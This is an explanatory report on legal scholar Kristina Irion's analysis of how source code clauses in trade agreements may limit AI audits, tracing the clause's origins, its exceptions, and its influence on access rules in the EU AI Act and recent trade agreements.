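# Kristina Irion on AI governance, trade agreements and the EU AI Act's reach abroad

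## Who is Kristina Irion, and why do trade agreements matter for AI rules?

Kristina Irion is a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). She studies how European law and international economic law govern digital technology that crosses borders, particularly how trade agreements limit the laws governments can pass on software, data and artificial intelligence. Countries that sign such agreements promise each other not to interfere with certain things, and since the 2010s some of those promises have concerned computer code. Irion's best-known argument is that these promises about code can hinder laws that require outside inspection of AI systems. She made it in a 2021 study for a consumer federation and again in a 2022 conference paper.

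### Career

Irion trained as a lawyer in Germany and took her doctorate at Martin Luther University, Halle-Wittenberg. Her thesis, on wholesale access to telecommunications networks under European competition law, came out in 2005, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Irion, Kristina*. She also took a master's degree in information technology and telecommunications law at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Early on she worked part-time for Berlin's data protection authority and as regulatory counsel for a German mobile network operator. In 2007 she joined Central European University, then in Budapest, and stayed on its staff until 2017. She spent part of that time on research leave in Amsterdam, on an EU fellowship to study how cloud computing affects people's control over their own records. She is now an associate professor at IViR and, according to CMPF's *Kristina Irion*,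 chairs the law school's committee for ethics and scientific integrity.

Much of her research began as commissioned advice. According to her IViR staff profile, *Dr. K. Irion*, she has advised the European Commission and Parliament, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the Council of Europe, the OECD, national governments and civil society groups. The Dutch government commissioned her to study AI and EU trade policy, and the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) commissioned the 2021 study on source code. She presented the source code study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission in January 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). The federation had a side in the debate, and its two-page summary of the study, *Trade Law and AI Regulation* (2021), called on the EU to narrow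 its proposed treaty text or to exempt rules on algorithmic accountability from it.

Since January 2026 Irion has led the Artificial Secrecy project, working with a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student. They are studying how EU digital and data law balances companies' claims to confidentiality against other people's need for information. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funds the project under a scheme that offers at most €400,000 per grant, according to Radboud University's *Seven successful Radboud proposals in NWO Open Competition M SGW*. Someone who suspects an online service of unlawful discrimination or deceptive practices needs evidence, but the company that holds it may call it secret. IViR says research by journalists, trade unions and consumer advocates can be a reason for transparency. Irion's earlier work dealt with the same conflict in treaties, and this project examines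 it in the EU's own legislation.

### What a trade agreement binds a state to do

A trade agreement is a contract between states. Each signatory, or "party", takes on obligations towards the others, and those obligations apply to what it does as a public authority: the laws it passes, the regulations it issues and the decisions its agencies make. A company cannot break a trade agreement, and ordinarily it cannot sue under one. If a Canadian software firm believes that an EU law breaks a promise the EU made to Canada, it must persuade the Canadian government to bring the case. Consumers also depend on their home state to complain when another country neglects its treaty duties on online consumer protection, as Irion (2021) notes in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*.

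The most important agreement for services is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in force since 1995. Its preamble recognises members' right to regulate services on their own territory. That right has limits, which depend largely on each member's "schedule", a list of the service sectors it agreed to open. The EU opened computer services almost without reservation in negotiations that ran from 1986 to 1993, when the sector was small and governments hardly regulated it.

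Nobody mentioned AI in those talks, but Irion argues that the GATS presumably covers it anyway, because the treaty classifies services by what they do, whatever technology they use. Machine learning that places online advertisements counts as an advertising service, and a search engine probably counts as data processing. It is still not entirely clear which category each digital service belongs to, but WTO tribunals have consistently found that the treaty covers digital commerce.

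When a member has opened a sector to foreign suppliers, it owes them "national treatment", which means treating them no less favourably than its own. The test looks at a rule's effects as well as its wording. Suppose a country orders every firm that scores loan applicants to keep its data on servers inside the country. The order applies to all firms, but a local firm may already have servers there, while a foreign one would have to build or rent them. A tribunal could find that the rule gives domestic firms a competitive advantage and so breaks the commitment. This is one way trade law reaches ordinary domestic regulation. A rule that burdens foreign and local suppliers equally should still pass the test.

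### Code, interfaces and audits

Source code is a program as programmers usually write it, in a language people can read. Another program converts it into object code, which the machine runs. An application programming interface, or API, lets other software send inputs to a system and receive its outputs.

Credit scoring shows why the difference matters. A scoring system turns an applicant's income, debts, address and payment history into a number that lenders use to make decisions. Suppose a regulator suspects that women receive lower scores than men with the same finances. In a white-box audit, inspectors read the system's code and, if it learned its rules from data, study the numerical weights, looking for a variable that stands in for sex. In a black-box audit, they submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in sex through the API and compare the scores, without examining the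 code or weights.

White-box audits are expensive and need specialists, and Irion recommends them chiefly for tracing the cause of a known problem. Her example is the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which American academics located the section of code used to cheat the emissions tests. Such an audit exposes a company's business secrets but often needs no personal data. Black-box audits tend to keep the code secret, but inspectors who work with real inputs and outputs may see real people's records. They can avoid this by using invented applicants, and Irion considers this kind of interface audit a good compromise in many cases. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, wanted to go further. For systems with serious potential for harm, such as those that determine creditworthiness, it recommended a live interface through which the authorities could monitor the system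 continuously.

Researchers can test some services from outside with only a user account. They can seldom test a credit scorer this way, because its interface is for banks, not the public, and companies often guard their APIs as closely as the algorithms behind them. An inspector will therefore usually need a law that requires the company to open its code or its interface. Other governments can then ask whether that law complies with the country's trade agreements.

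### Where the source code clause came from

Trade negotiators wrote rules on source code to address a different problem, forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company hand over technology as a condition of doing business in the country. A manufacturer that has to file its software with a certification office may worry that the code will reach a local competitor. *Electronic Commerce*, a chapter by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), traces the concern to China and India, which had adopted or discussed measures requiring access to the source code of software inside devices. Other countries asked at the WTO for a review of those measures. METI also worried that any government might later try something similar to help its own industry.

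The answer was the source code clause, a treaty provision that bars governments from requiring the transfer of, or access to, source code owned by a person or company of another party. Its exceptions differ between agreements. Irion does not dispute the original grievance, writing in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that forcing a foreign company to divulge its code to a government or a local business partner "is considered extortionate".

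She dates the first binding clauses to 2018, the year of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) among eleven Pacific Rim countries, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), and the Economic Partnership Agreement between the EU and Japan. But METI reports that Japan had already put a source code provision into its agreement with Mongolia. The two countries signed that agreement in February 2015, and it took effect in June 2016, according to UNCTAD's *Agreement between Japan and Mongolia for an Economic Partnership*. The CPTPP also took over the text of the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States helped to negotiate and then abandoned. So 2018 is better understood as the year the clause entered agreements between large economies.

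Irion points out that nobody accuses the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States of forcing technology out of foreign companies, yet they wrote the source code clause into agreements with one another. She argues that they regard it as a "gold standard" and want it in as many treaties as possible, to strengthen their position in later negotiations with other countries. China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 Asia-Pacific agreement that has no source code clause. The EU and the United States challenged Chinese technology transfer rules at the WTO in 2018 under existing treaties, and China has since outlawed the requirements they complained about.

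For domestic law, the most important feature of a source code clause is that it doesn't compare how local and foreign firms are treated. Take a law that makes every credit-scoring firm, local or foreign, deposit its code with a regulator before it can offer its service. Under national treatment, the government can defend the law because it burdens all firms equally. That defence fails under a source code clause, which protects the software itself, so the law breaches the clause as soon as one of the firms comes from another country that is party to the agreement. The state can still inspect its own companies' code, but a regulator who could examine only domestic systems would miss a large part of the market because, as Irion stresses, consumers routinely use AI services from abroad. She found that the EU's trade policy documents of the time referred to electronic commerce but did not mention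 AI.

### The general exceptions

A government that has broken a trade commitment can still defend its law. The source code clause usually has its own exceptions, such as those for courts and competition authorities. Trade agreements also contain general exceptions, commonly modeled on Article XIV of the GATS. Separate national security exceptions are easier to invoke, but a law on fair lending would hardly qualify. Suppose a country requires an independent body to audit every credit-scoring system, including its code, before the system goes on the market, and another country complains.

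The defending government must first connect its law to an aim listed in Article XIV of the GATS. These aims include protecting public morals, public order and health, and securing compliance with other GATS-consistent laws, including those on deceptive practices and privacy. The list does not specifically mention fair or safe AI, so the government would argue that audits help enforce its anti-discrimination or consumer laws. Irion expects this step to be "relatively straightforward".

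The next test is necessity, which she expects to be the main point of dispute. The tribunal weighs what the law contributes to its aim against how much it restricts trade, and asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The complaining country would propose that companies audit themselves, or that the regulator investigate after something has gone wrong. The government might reply that a firm has little reason to look hard for its own bias, and that an applicant who gets a low score rarely learns why. The government would have few outside authorities to cite. When Irion wrote in 2021, there was no accepted international standard for external audits of AI, and the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which favours transparency and accountability, did not mention inspection. No case had tested how a tribunal would balance the risks of AI against trade.

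If the law passes that test, the tribunal turns to the article's opening words, known as the chapeau. Under these, the government must not apply its law in a way that amounts to "arbitrary" or "unjustifiable" discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Irion says an audit law might fail here if it accepts audits only from certified testing centres and most of those are in the government's own country, or if it demands audits in one industry but not in another without a good reason.

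Trade lawyers use the term "policy space" for the range of laws that a government can still adopt without breaking its trade commitments. Irion compares the space left for public-interest laws to the hole in a doughnut, an image she takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. She notes that a government that wants to justify its law bears the burden of proof.

Irion calls the test for using the general exceptions "very hard to satisfy", but it is harder to establish how narrow they are in practice. Her evidence is a 2015 count by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that only one of 44 attempts to use the exceptions had succeeded. Public Citizen was arguing against the Trans-Pacific Partnership at the time, and it later managed a 5,000-dollar grant that supported Irion's 2022 paper. The count is also more than ten years old and covers disputes over goods as well as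 services. It leaves out every law that no other government challenged, so it cannot show how often trade rules actually stop a public-interest law. It does give a government reason to avoid having to rely on the exceptions, and to look closely at what a source code clause covers before signing one.

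## How could a treaty clause on source code block an AI audit?

Suppose a country passes a law requiring every company that scores loan applicants there to let an independent auditor test its system once a year. The auditor submits invented applicants through an API, without seeing the code. One of the companies comes from a country whose trade agreement with the first country has a source code clause. In the 2021 study, Irion argued that even a law like this would breach the clause, and that the government would need an exception to keep the law.

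The 2022 paper, *Algorithms Off-limits?*, makes the same case to researchers who study fairness and accountability in computing. It draws on the 2021 study and restates its analysis. The federation vzbv commissioned the study. Irion acknowledges that the paper received a grant from the Digital Trade Alliance, which Public Citizen managed.

### What counts as source code

None of the agreements Irion examined defines "source code of software". Tribunals interpret undefined treaty terms under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading them in good faith and by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Irion takes the ordinary meaning from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines source code as "a program in a source language". This definition covers any program, including minor ones with no commercial value, so the clause protects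 much more than business secrets.

An algorithm is a set of rules for solving a problem. A programmer has to write it in a programming language before a computer can follow it, and from then on Irion counts it as source code. Only the uncoded idea of the algorithm falls outside the clause. The USMCA expressly protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The EU's proposal for the WTO talks, the main target of the 2021 study, did not mention algorithms. Irion thinks this makes no difference, because the North American wording confirms that algorithms take the form of source code. A government defending its audit law could answer that the USMCA's negotiators would hardly have added those words if "source code" already covered algorithms.

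Machine-learning models are harder to classify as source code. The core of a learned credit-scoring model is a set of numerical weights, which nobody wrote in a programming language. Irion acknowledges that predictive models express statistical relationships, not a series of steps, but argues that machine-generated code and graphical programming languages still count as source code. She cites two Wikipedia entries for this, and the 2022 paper supports the point by quoting the 2021 study. This support is weak, and the point matters because an auditor may learn more from the weights than from the program that runs them.

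### From code to interfaces

Irion concludes that the clause also protects APIs, because programmers write them in source code. The treaties don't define "access" or "transfer" either, and she says trade law commonly gives such terms a wide meaning when a measure restricts trade. So a law that requires audits would breach the clause even if the auditors only query the algorithm through an interface. Whether the credit-scoring law breaches the clause depends entirely on this reasoning, because its auditor only queries the algorithm that way.

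Using a program is different from having access to its source code. In an interface audit, the auditor sends in an applicant's details and gets back a score, and learns no more about the code than a bank that buys scores the same way. Irion values these audits because they don't disclose the algorithm's code. If a query counted as access to source code, a law requiring banks to let customers check their balances online would also breach the clause.

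Irion accepts consequences almost as broad. She expects the clause to conflict with rules on information security, interface design and interoperability (making different companies' software work together). She sees these conflicts as reasons to drop or narrow the clause. A tribunal might instead take them as a sign that this reading of the clause is too broad. Tribunals have to consider a treaty's purpose, and governments have justified the clause as a defence against forced technology transfer.

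The argument is stronger against a law that requires a company to build a new interface. If the foreign scoring company had no API suitable for audits and the law required it to create one to a standard design, it would have to write or change code. The CPTPP expressly lets governments require changes to code, and Irion infers that without this permission the clause would probably forbid such requirements. That may be right, but negotiators sometimes include a permission only to remove doubt, and a company can change its code without showing it to anyone.

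On 1 October 2024, Irion and seven other scholars, including Jones and Collins, stated the claim about APIs more cautiously in written evidence to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which was examining digital trade. They wrote that even a relatively narrow interpretation of source code "may reasonably include" APIs. Computer scientists had also told them that the field has no settled definition of source code, and so no ordinary meaning for a tribunal to rely on. This weakens the dictionary step in the 2021 study. But the clause is no safer for governments, because a complaining country could then argue that it covers training data as well. Because the evidence has eight authors, it doesn't show whether Irion herself had become less sure.

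In 2021 Irion wrote that there was "currently no experience" with such a clause, and the 2024 evidence cites no trade ruling on one. It does cite New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state. According to Jones and colleagues, the tribunal found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in the design of algorithms and in training data. New Zealand then stopped negotiating source code clauses. But the tribunal was not deciding a trade dispute, and its finding doesn't establish which audits the clause permits.

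### What the exceptions allow

The clause's own exceptions might still save the audit law, depending on the agreement.

| Agreement | What the clause protects | Who may still demand code | The yearly credit-scoring audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | No general exception for regulators or courts; patent rules still apply, and governments may require changes to code | No exception fits |
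| USMCA | All software, and algorithms expressed in its source code | A regulatory body or judicial authority, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Probably no exception, because the duty is general and the auditor is private |
| EU-UK | All software | Courts and administrative tribunals, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public safety of users online | Probably no exception, unless the general exceptions or the rule for financial regulation apply |

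The CPTPP has the narrowest exceptions, but its ban covers only "mass-market software", which may not include a scoring system built for a handful of lenders. Unlike the EU-UK clause, the CPTPP and the USMCA also forbid demands for code only when a government makes them a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of the software. A law that bars unaudited companies from selling scores would impose such a condition. If the law only fined those companies, the government could more easily argue that the ban does not apply.

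The USMCA lets a regulator demand source code for a "specific" investigation or examination, if it guards against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator that suspects one company of marking women down may therefore demand its code, and the company keeps any trade secret protection it had. A yearly audit of every company, suspected or not, is hard to describe as a specific investigation. The government would have a better case if its own regulator did the auditing and opened a separate examination of each company.

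The EU-UK exceptions are mainly for courts and competition authorities, and the one for the safety of online users doesn't obviously cover fair lending. The agreement does confirm that the general exceptions apply to certification procedures, as does a "prudential carve-out", which protects financial regulation aimed at, for example, the stability of banks. A government might use the carve-out by arguing that lenders make bad loans when they rely on faulty scores, but that would be difficult if the law's stated aim was equal treatment of women. The EU's WTO proposal had similar wording on certification, which Irion takes as a sign that the EU's negotiators expected the clause to conflict with certification rules that require access to code. This is good evidence for her claim about white-box audits, though it doesn't support her claim about APIs.

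Irion reads the clause's exceptions as protecting the powers that authorities use in individual cases, usually after something has gone wrong. They don't cover a general duty to undergo audits, so the government has to rely on the general exceptions and prove that the duty is necessary. The clause's exceptions also benefit only public bodies, so they wouldn't cover a law that gave journalists or academics access to code or, on Irion's reading, to an API. She therefore considered a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act, then still a proposal, inconsistent with the clause because it would let approved researchers study data from very large online platforms through APIs.

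Leaving audits to individual investigations is a problem in practice because an investigation needs evidence to begin. A court will usually order a company to disclose information only after someone has sued, and Irion points out that the claimant often needs facts that only the company has, such as how it treated other customers. In one of her invented cases, a booking platform gives a man who works for a wine retailer poor personality scores because its software misread his social media posts about Greek mythology and his photographs of wine. He gets the score for substance abuse deleted, but never learns that the software also rated him for psychopathy. A digital rights group eventually discovers the bias by comparing the results of identical requests from 70 volunteers. An API for auditors would have made this comparison much easier.

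### Copyright, trade secrets and the 2021 proposals

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, already requires members to protect computer programs by copyright, and code can also qualify for protection as a trade secret. Irion says the source code clause adds a third protection, a "quasi-proprietary right" that nobody has properly justified. She thinks any new rule on code would belong in TRIPS. The older laws also have limits that the clause lacks. For example, UK and EU copyright law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a program to work out the ideas behind it. Jones and colleagues warn that the clause could undermine this.

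Copyright and trade secret law overlap only partly with the source code clause, though. Copyright mainly restricts copying, and a regulator may only want to read the code. On trade secrets, Irion quotes Sanya Reid Smith's analysis that TRIPS only requires countries to let owners sue people who obtain or use their secrets in a dishonest commercial manner. The source code clause goes further because it restricts governments even when they have no commercial motive. It therefore adds protection, and the disagreement is over whether companies need it.

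The 2021 study gave the European Commission two options. The Commission could give up the clause while it worked out how the clause affects EU digital policy, or it could keep a narrower clause, for which Irion drafted two alternative texts. One limits the ban on demanding source code to cases where governments want to use the code "in a dishonest commercial manner". The other keeps the general ban but lets governments require audits of algorithms that help secure compliance with their laws, provided they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure.

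The credit-scoring law would probably be safe under either text. Under the first, the other country would have to prove a dishonest purpose. Under the second, the government would only have to show that audits contribute to compliance, which is easier than proving them necessary. The government could also use private auditors, because the text doesn't specify who must carry out the audits. However, the draft doesn't mention APIs, so there could still be a dispute over laws that require companies to build them.

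### The 2024 proposals

The UK's digital trade agreement with Ukraine has a broader exception. Regulators, judicial authorities and "designated conformity assessment bodies" may demand code for an investigation, inspection or examination, and the word "specific" no longer appears. Jones and colleagues welcome this as significant progress because it allows checks before a product goes on sale as well as investigations afterwards. Under a footnote, the clause protects an algorithm embedded in code but not the same algorithm expressed in another form, such as prose, so a regulator could still ask for a written explanation of how a scoring system works.

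They also find gaps in the agreement. It does not define a designated conformity assessment body, so the private auditor in the credit-scoring example may not qualify. The exception doesn't help consumer groups, trade unions and local authorities that are not regulators if they want to check a system before it is introduced. It also doesn't cover disputes that people settle outside court, though a rejected applicant in mediation with a lender might need information about the scoring system as much as one in a lawsuit. Finally, the agreement doesn't explicitly preserve the public-interest exceptions in UK copyright and trade secret law.

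If the UK keeps the clause, Jones and colleagues want it to define source code narrowly and explicitly exclude APIs. They would also base the exception for conformity assessments on the task, so that it covers assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator or judicial authority, including those by an auditor the regulator appoints. They suggest a broader exception too, modelled on the EU's treaty language for privacy, that would let each government adopt the measures "it deems appropriate". Governments would then not have to renegotiate the exceptions whenever the technology changes.

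But in a policy brief eight days later, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) say they would rather remove the clause altogether. Trade agreements would instead protect code under their articles on trade secrets, and only against access, disclosure or use contrary to honest commercial practices. This proposal is close to the first of Irion's 2021 drafts. A company could then enforce its rights itself, without persuading its government to bring a case. Jones and colleagues concede in their evidence that this would depend on how well the other country's law protects trade secrets in practice.

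### The case for the clause

Supporters of these clauses fear that governments will use audits as a pretext to obtain source code. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made this argument in a 2020 submission to the European Commission's consultation on AI rules. In a passage Irion quotes, it wrote that clauses like the one in the USMCA make governments less likely to cite "algorithmic transparency" as an excuse to demand code and pass it to local firms. American negotiators had similar concerns. Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei (2024), in *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*, report that the United States used its trade agreements to remove measures that large American technology companies saw as obstacles to their business, including forced transfer of source code.

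Irion replies that the submission shows how easily a government's opponents can present an ordinary safety check as protectionism. It also helps her case by showing that a supporter of the clause had already connected it with AI audits. But it doesn't show that the supporter was wrong about the risk, since a dishonest government could misuse an audit law. Her own draft requires safeguards against disclosure for this reason.

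In 2024, Jones and colleagues found little compelling evidence that the clause gives companies extra protection, partly because the governments that force technology transfers have not signed treaties containing it. This is a strong point about past abuses, but it is a weaker answer to the Japanese trade ministry's worry that other governments might adopt such measures later. The clause could discourage those governments from starting, and that effect would leave little evidence.

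Other scholars accept the treaties as they are and ask regulators to adapt. Mitchell, Let and Tang, in *AI Regulation and the Protection of Source Code* (2023), advise AI regulators to limit demands for source code to "exceptional situations", meaning systems that pose a high risk to public morals, public order, life or health. A yearly audit of every credit scorer would be hard to justify on that advice if it required source code. Jones and colleagues quote the passage but conclude instead that governments should change the treaties if the general exceptions leave so little room.

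How much the clause matters also depends on what auditors can learn from code. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) cautions that examining code often reveals little, because many systems can only be judged in use. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) also questions the value of inspecting machine learning code, and adds that too much transparency could hurt small companies more than large ones. But it accepts that authorities need code in serious cases, such as accident investigations. If these papers are right, a clause that protected only written code and allowed specific investigations would hinder auditors fairly little, and most of the harm Irion predicts would depend on her reading of APIs.

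Jones and colleagues put more weight on access to a system's internals. They say auditors may need a model's weights, its training data and records of its development. Developers are reluctant to give outsiders this access, so auditors usually rely on black-box tests. A poor audit can lead the public to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. A clause that covered models and training data could therefore prevent thorough audits even if every API stayed open.

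## How have trade rules shaped the EU AI Act and its reach abroad?

The treaty that most concerned Irion in 2021 was the electronic commerce agreement that WTO members were negotiating, because it could have spread the source code clause to dozens of countries at once. The negotiators left the clause out of the text they finished in July 2024, but the EU has kept putting it into agreements with individual countries. Commission documents also connect the clause with the drafting of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, which applies to foreign as well as European companies.

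### The clause since 2022

The United States had put the clause into the USMCA and supported it in the WTO talks, but in October 2023 the Office of the US Trade Representative withdrew its support there for provisions on source code and data flows. In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a background paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) writes that the office warned such provisions could mean "massive malpractice" and even "policy suicide". The office worried that the government would bind itself before Congress had decided how to regulate technology companies. Irion had similarly suggested in 2021 that the EU give up the clause until the Commission had worked out its effects.

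The WTO e-commerce agreement covers electronic signatures, paperless trade and personal data protection, and it bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, according to Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis*. It is not yet in force. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires every member's consent, which the participants sought without success in February and December 2025, according to a declaration on the Japanese foreign ministry's website. On 28 March 2026, 66 members with about 70% of world trade adopted interim arrangements to apply it among themselves (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026). eTrade for all (2026) puts the number at 67 and reports that 73 members supported the text in June. The participants hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working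 to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026).

Countries make many of their digital trade rules in bilateral and regional agreements, according to the sustainable development institute IISD (2025). The EU has concluded stand-alone digital trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea, and both bar governments from demanding source code, with exceptions for public authorities. In a paper EDRi published in April 2025, Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the exceptions offer little assurance and that the ban could obstruct enforcement of the AI Act. EDRi had not yet seen the Korean text, so the detailed criticism applies to the Singapore agreement. Domínguez de Olazábal urges the European Parliament to make changes a condition of ratifying both agreements, and the Commission to review all its source code provisions. The House of Lords committee that took evidence from Irion and her colleagues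 had recommended a similar review for the UK.

Berggren, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, takes the opposite view in *Priorities for EU digital trade in a new world order*, calling these agreements "great achievements" because they give European companies better market access and more predictable rules on data. The article does not discuss source code, so it does not answer the objection to this clause.

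### The India agreement and an audit law

The EU and India finished negotiating a trade agreement in January 2026. Its Article 9.9 bars a government from requiring source code as a condition of importing, exporting, distributing, selling or using software, or products that contain it, such as medical devices and smart meters. Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, describes two exceptions. Authorities may obtain code for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement actions and court proceedings if they have a legitimate policy objective and keep the code confidential. They may also obtain it, in a proportionate and targeted way, to remedy a breach of competition law or remove barriers to entry in digital markets.

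Kushe, a trade adviser at Deloitte in India who writes in a personal capacity, considers both exceptions reactive. On this reading, a regulator sees the code only after a case has begun, but the best time to find bias in a lending system is before anyone uses it.

If India required a yearly audit of every credit-scoring system, including its code, its regulator could argue that this was an "inspection" or "examination", since those words don't obviously require suspicion. Food inspectors, for example, visit restaurants that nobody has complained about. The USMCA permits only a "specific" examination, but Kushe mentions no such limit in the Indian text. India would find it harder to defend a law that kept systems off the market until they passed a code review, because a tribunal might regard that as a licensing condition rather than an examination. A law that left the audits to private firms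 would be harder still to defend, since the exceptions are for public authorities.

Kushe also compares the text with India's agreement with the UK, which has two helpful footnotes. One, as in the UK's agreement with Ukraine, leaves an algorithm unprotected when it appears outside the code. The other recognises "algorithmic accountability" and lets authorities make companies preserve code and hand it over for investigations. The EU agreement has neither footnote, and it doesn't oblige companies to keep logs of what their systems did. Without the footnotes, companies have more room to dispute what the agreement protects. The point about logs is weaker, because India can require them under its own law without a treaty's permission. A record of past applicants and their scores would also be hard to describe as source code, even on Irion's broad reading.

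According to Kushe, the result is lopsided because the EU can inspect AI systems under the AI Act, while India has limited its own power to do so. But the EU is bound by the same agreement and needs the same exceptions to defend the AI Act against an Indian complaint. India could copy the AI Act's rule on source code and defend it under those exceptions. It can also ask for explicit audit rights when the agreement is reviewed after five years.

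### The trade department and the draft AI Act

Article 207(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the Council and the Commission responsible for keeping trade agreements compatible with the EU's internal policies. In 2021 Irion relied on this article to argue that the Commission should check the source code clause against its plans for AI. To find out whether it had, in June 2022 she asked the Commission's trade department, DG Trade, for documents from 2017 onwards on digital trade that mentioned source code, trade secrets, algorithms or AI (Irion, 2022, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*). She particularly wanted legal assessments of whether the clause was compatible with EU law. DG Trade asked her to clarify the request, then gave itself until August to answer. The website that published the correspondence lists the request as partially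 successful.

In 2023 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euractiv on internal documents that Irion had obtained through a freedom of information request, probably this one. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, DG Trade had made several requests to the Commission's digital policy department about the draft AI Act. Bertuzzi wrote that a digital trade agreement was the basis for restricting public authorities' and external auditors' access to source code.

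The European Commission published its proposal, *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, in April 2021, three months after Irion had presented her study to some of its officials. Article 64 gave market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, "full access" to a company's training, validation and testing data, including through APIs. They could access source code only if they made a reasoned request and needed the code to assess whether a high-risk system met the Act's requirements. High-risk systems, which include credit scoring, are subject to strict duties under the Act because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights.

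An official from the digital department explained these conditions to national governments that October. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021) lists them on a slide with the note "in line with ongoing international negotiations related to source code protection". The slide has no such note beside access to data, even though companies might have to provide that access through an API. Irion had argued that a similar duty in the proposed Digital Services Act conflicted with the clause. The Commission's officials apparently either disagreed or did not think the conflict serious enough to limit access to data.

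Gross's note shows that officials had the trade talks in mind, but they may have either written the conditions to suit the negotiations or chosen them for other reasons and then found that they fitted. Bertuzzi's account is stronger evidence of influence, because it describes requests from the trade department and a restriction based on a trade agreement, but it can't show how much access the Commission would have proposed without the source code clause. EU law also protects trade secrets and requires public authorities to act proportionately, and either principle could have led to similar conditions.

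Software companies also pressed for limits on access to source code. According to Newman's *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access* (2024), the industry lobby BSA warned in a 2023 position paper that such access would require "a very high level of technical understanding" of each system and would put trade secrets at risk. The position paper came too late to influence the Commission's proposal, but it could have affected the final negotiations.

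A different request led to a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked for everything DG Trade had sent or received about the AI Act since it was proposed. The Commission identified 14 documents. It withheld two entirely and parts of two others, partly because disclosure might weaken its position in the WTO talks and in bilateral negotiations. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission released more in September 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act and some of the negotiations had ended. The Ombudsman closed the case as settled that November.

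The organisation had argued that the public should know whether the EU puts trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking. The Ombudsman decided only whether the Commission had made an obvious error in keeping parts of the documents secret. According to the decision, DG Trade contributed to the Act on matters within its remit. The Commission's reason for secrecy also confirms that it held papers about the AI Act that it thought could help other governments in trade talks.

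### Access to code and models in the adopted Act

The adopted Act sets stricter conditions for access to source code than the Commission had proposed. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority must still make a reasoned request, and paragraph 13 also requires two conditions to be met. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and checks based on the company's data and documentation must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

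The proposal did not contain this last condition, so Gross's slide and the trade department's requests about the original draft can't explain it on their own. The Council of the EU (2022), where national governments negotiate EU laws, revised the articles on market surveillance during 2022 to clarify what information, particularly source code, authorities should be able to see. The condition resembles the necessity test in trade law, and this would help the EU defend the Act in a trade dispute. The resemblance doesn't prove that the condition came from trade law, because the principle of proportionality in EU law also favours the less intrusive measure.

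If a regulator suspects that a credit scorer marks women down, the condition mostly determines the order of its investigation. The regulator would study the company's documentation and data, test the system with invented applicants, and then ask for the code if it still couldn't tell whether the system complied. This order is close to Irion's advice on white-box audits. But the Act rules out routine code audits of every company, and paragraph 13 doesn't give journalists, consumer groups or trade unions access to code.

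In June 2025 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) asked the EU to remove the provisions on source code access when it simplified its digital laws. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the version of 27 July 2026 still contained paragraph 13, which provides for this access.

The Commission has wider powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has already requested isn't enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. For either purpose, the Commission may request access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". When it investigates a systemic risk, it doesn't have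 to exhaust other tests first.

The European Commission later set detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It adopted them on 20 July 2026, and they entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for a model's weights as well as its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logging so that the company can't track the evaluators. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

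The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do this work. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in the previous 12 months, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential. This makes outside auditors easier to defend under a source code clause, because they work on behalf of a public authority that can use the clause's exceptions.

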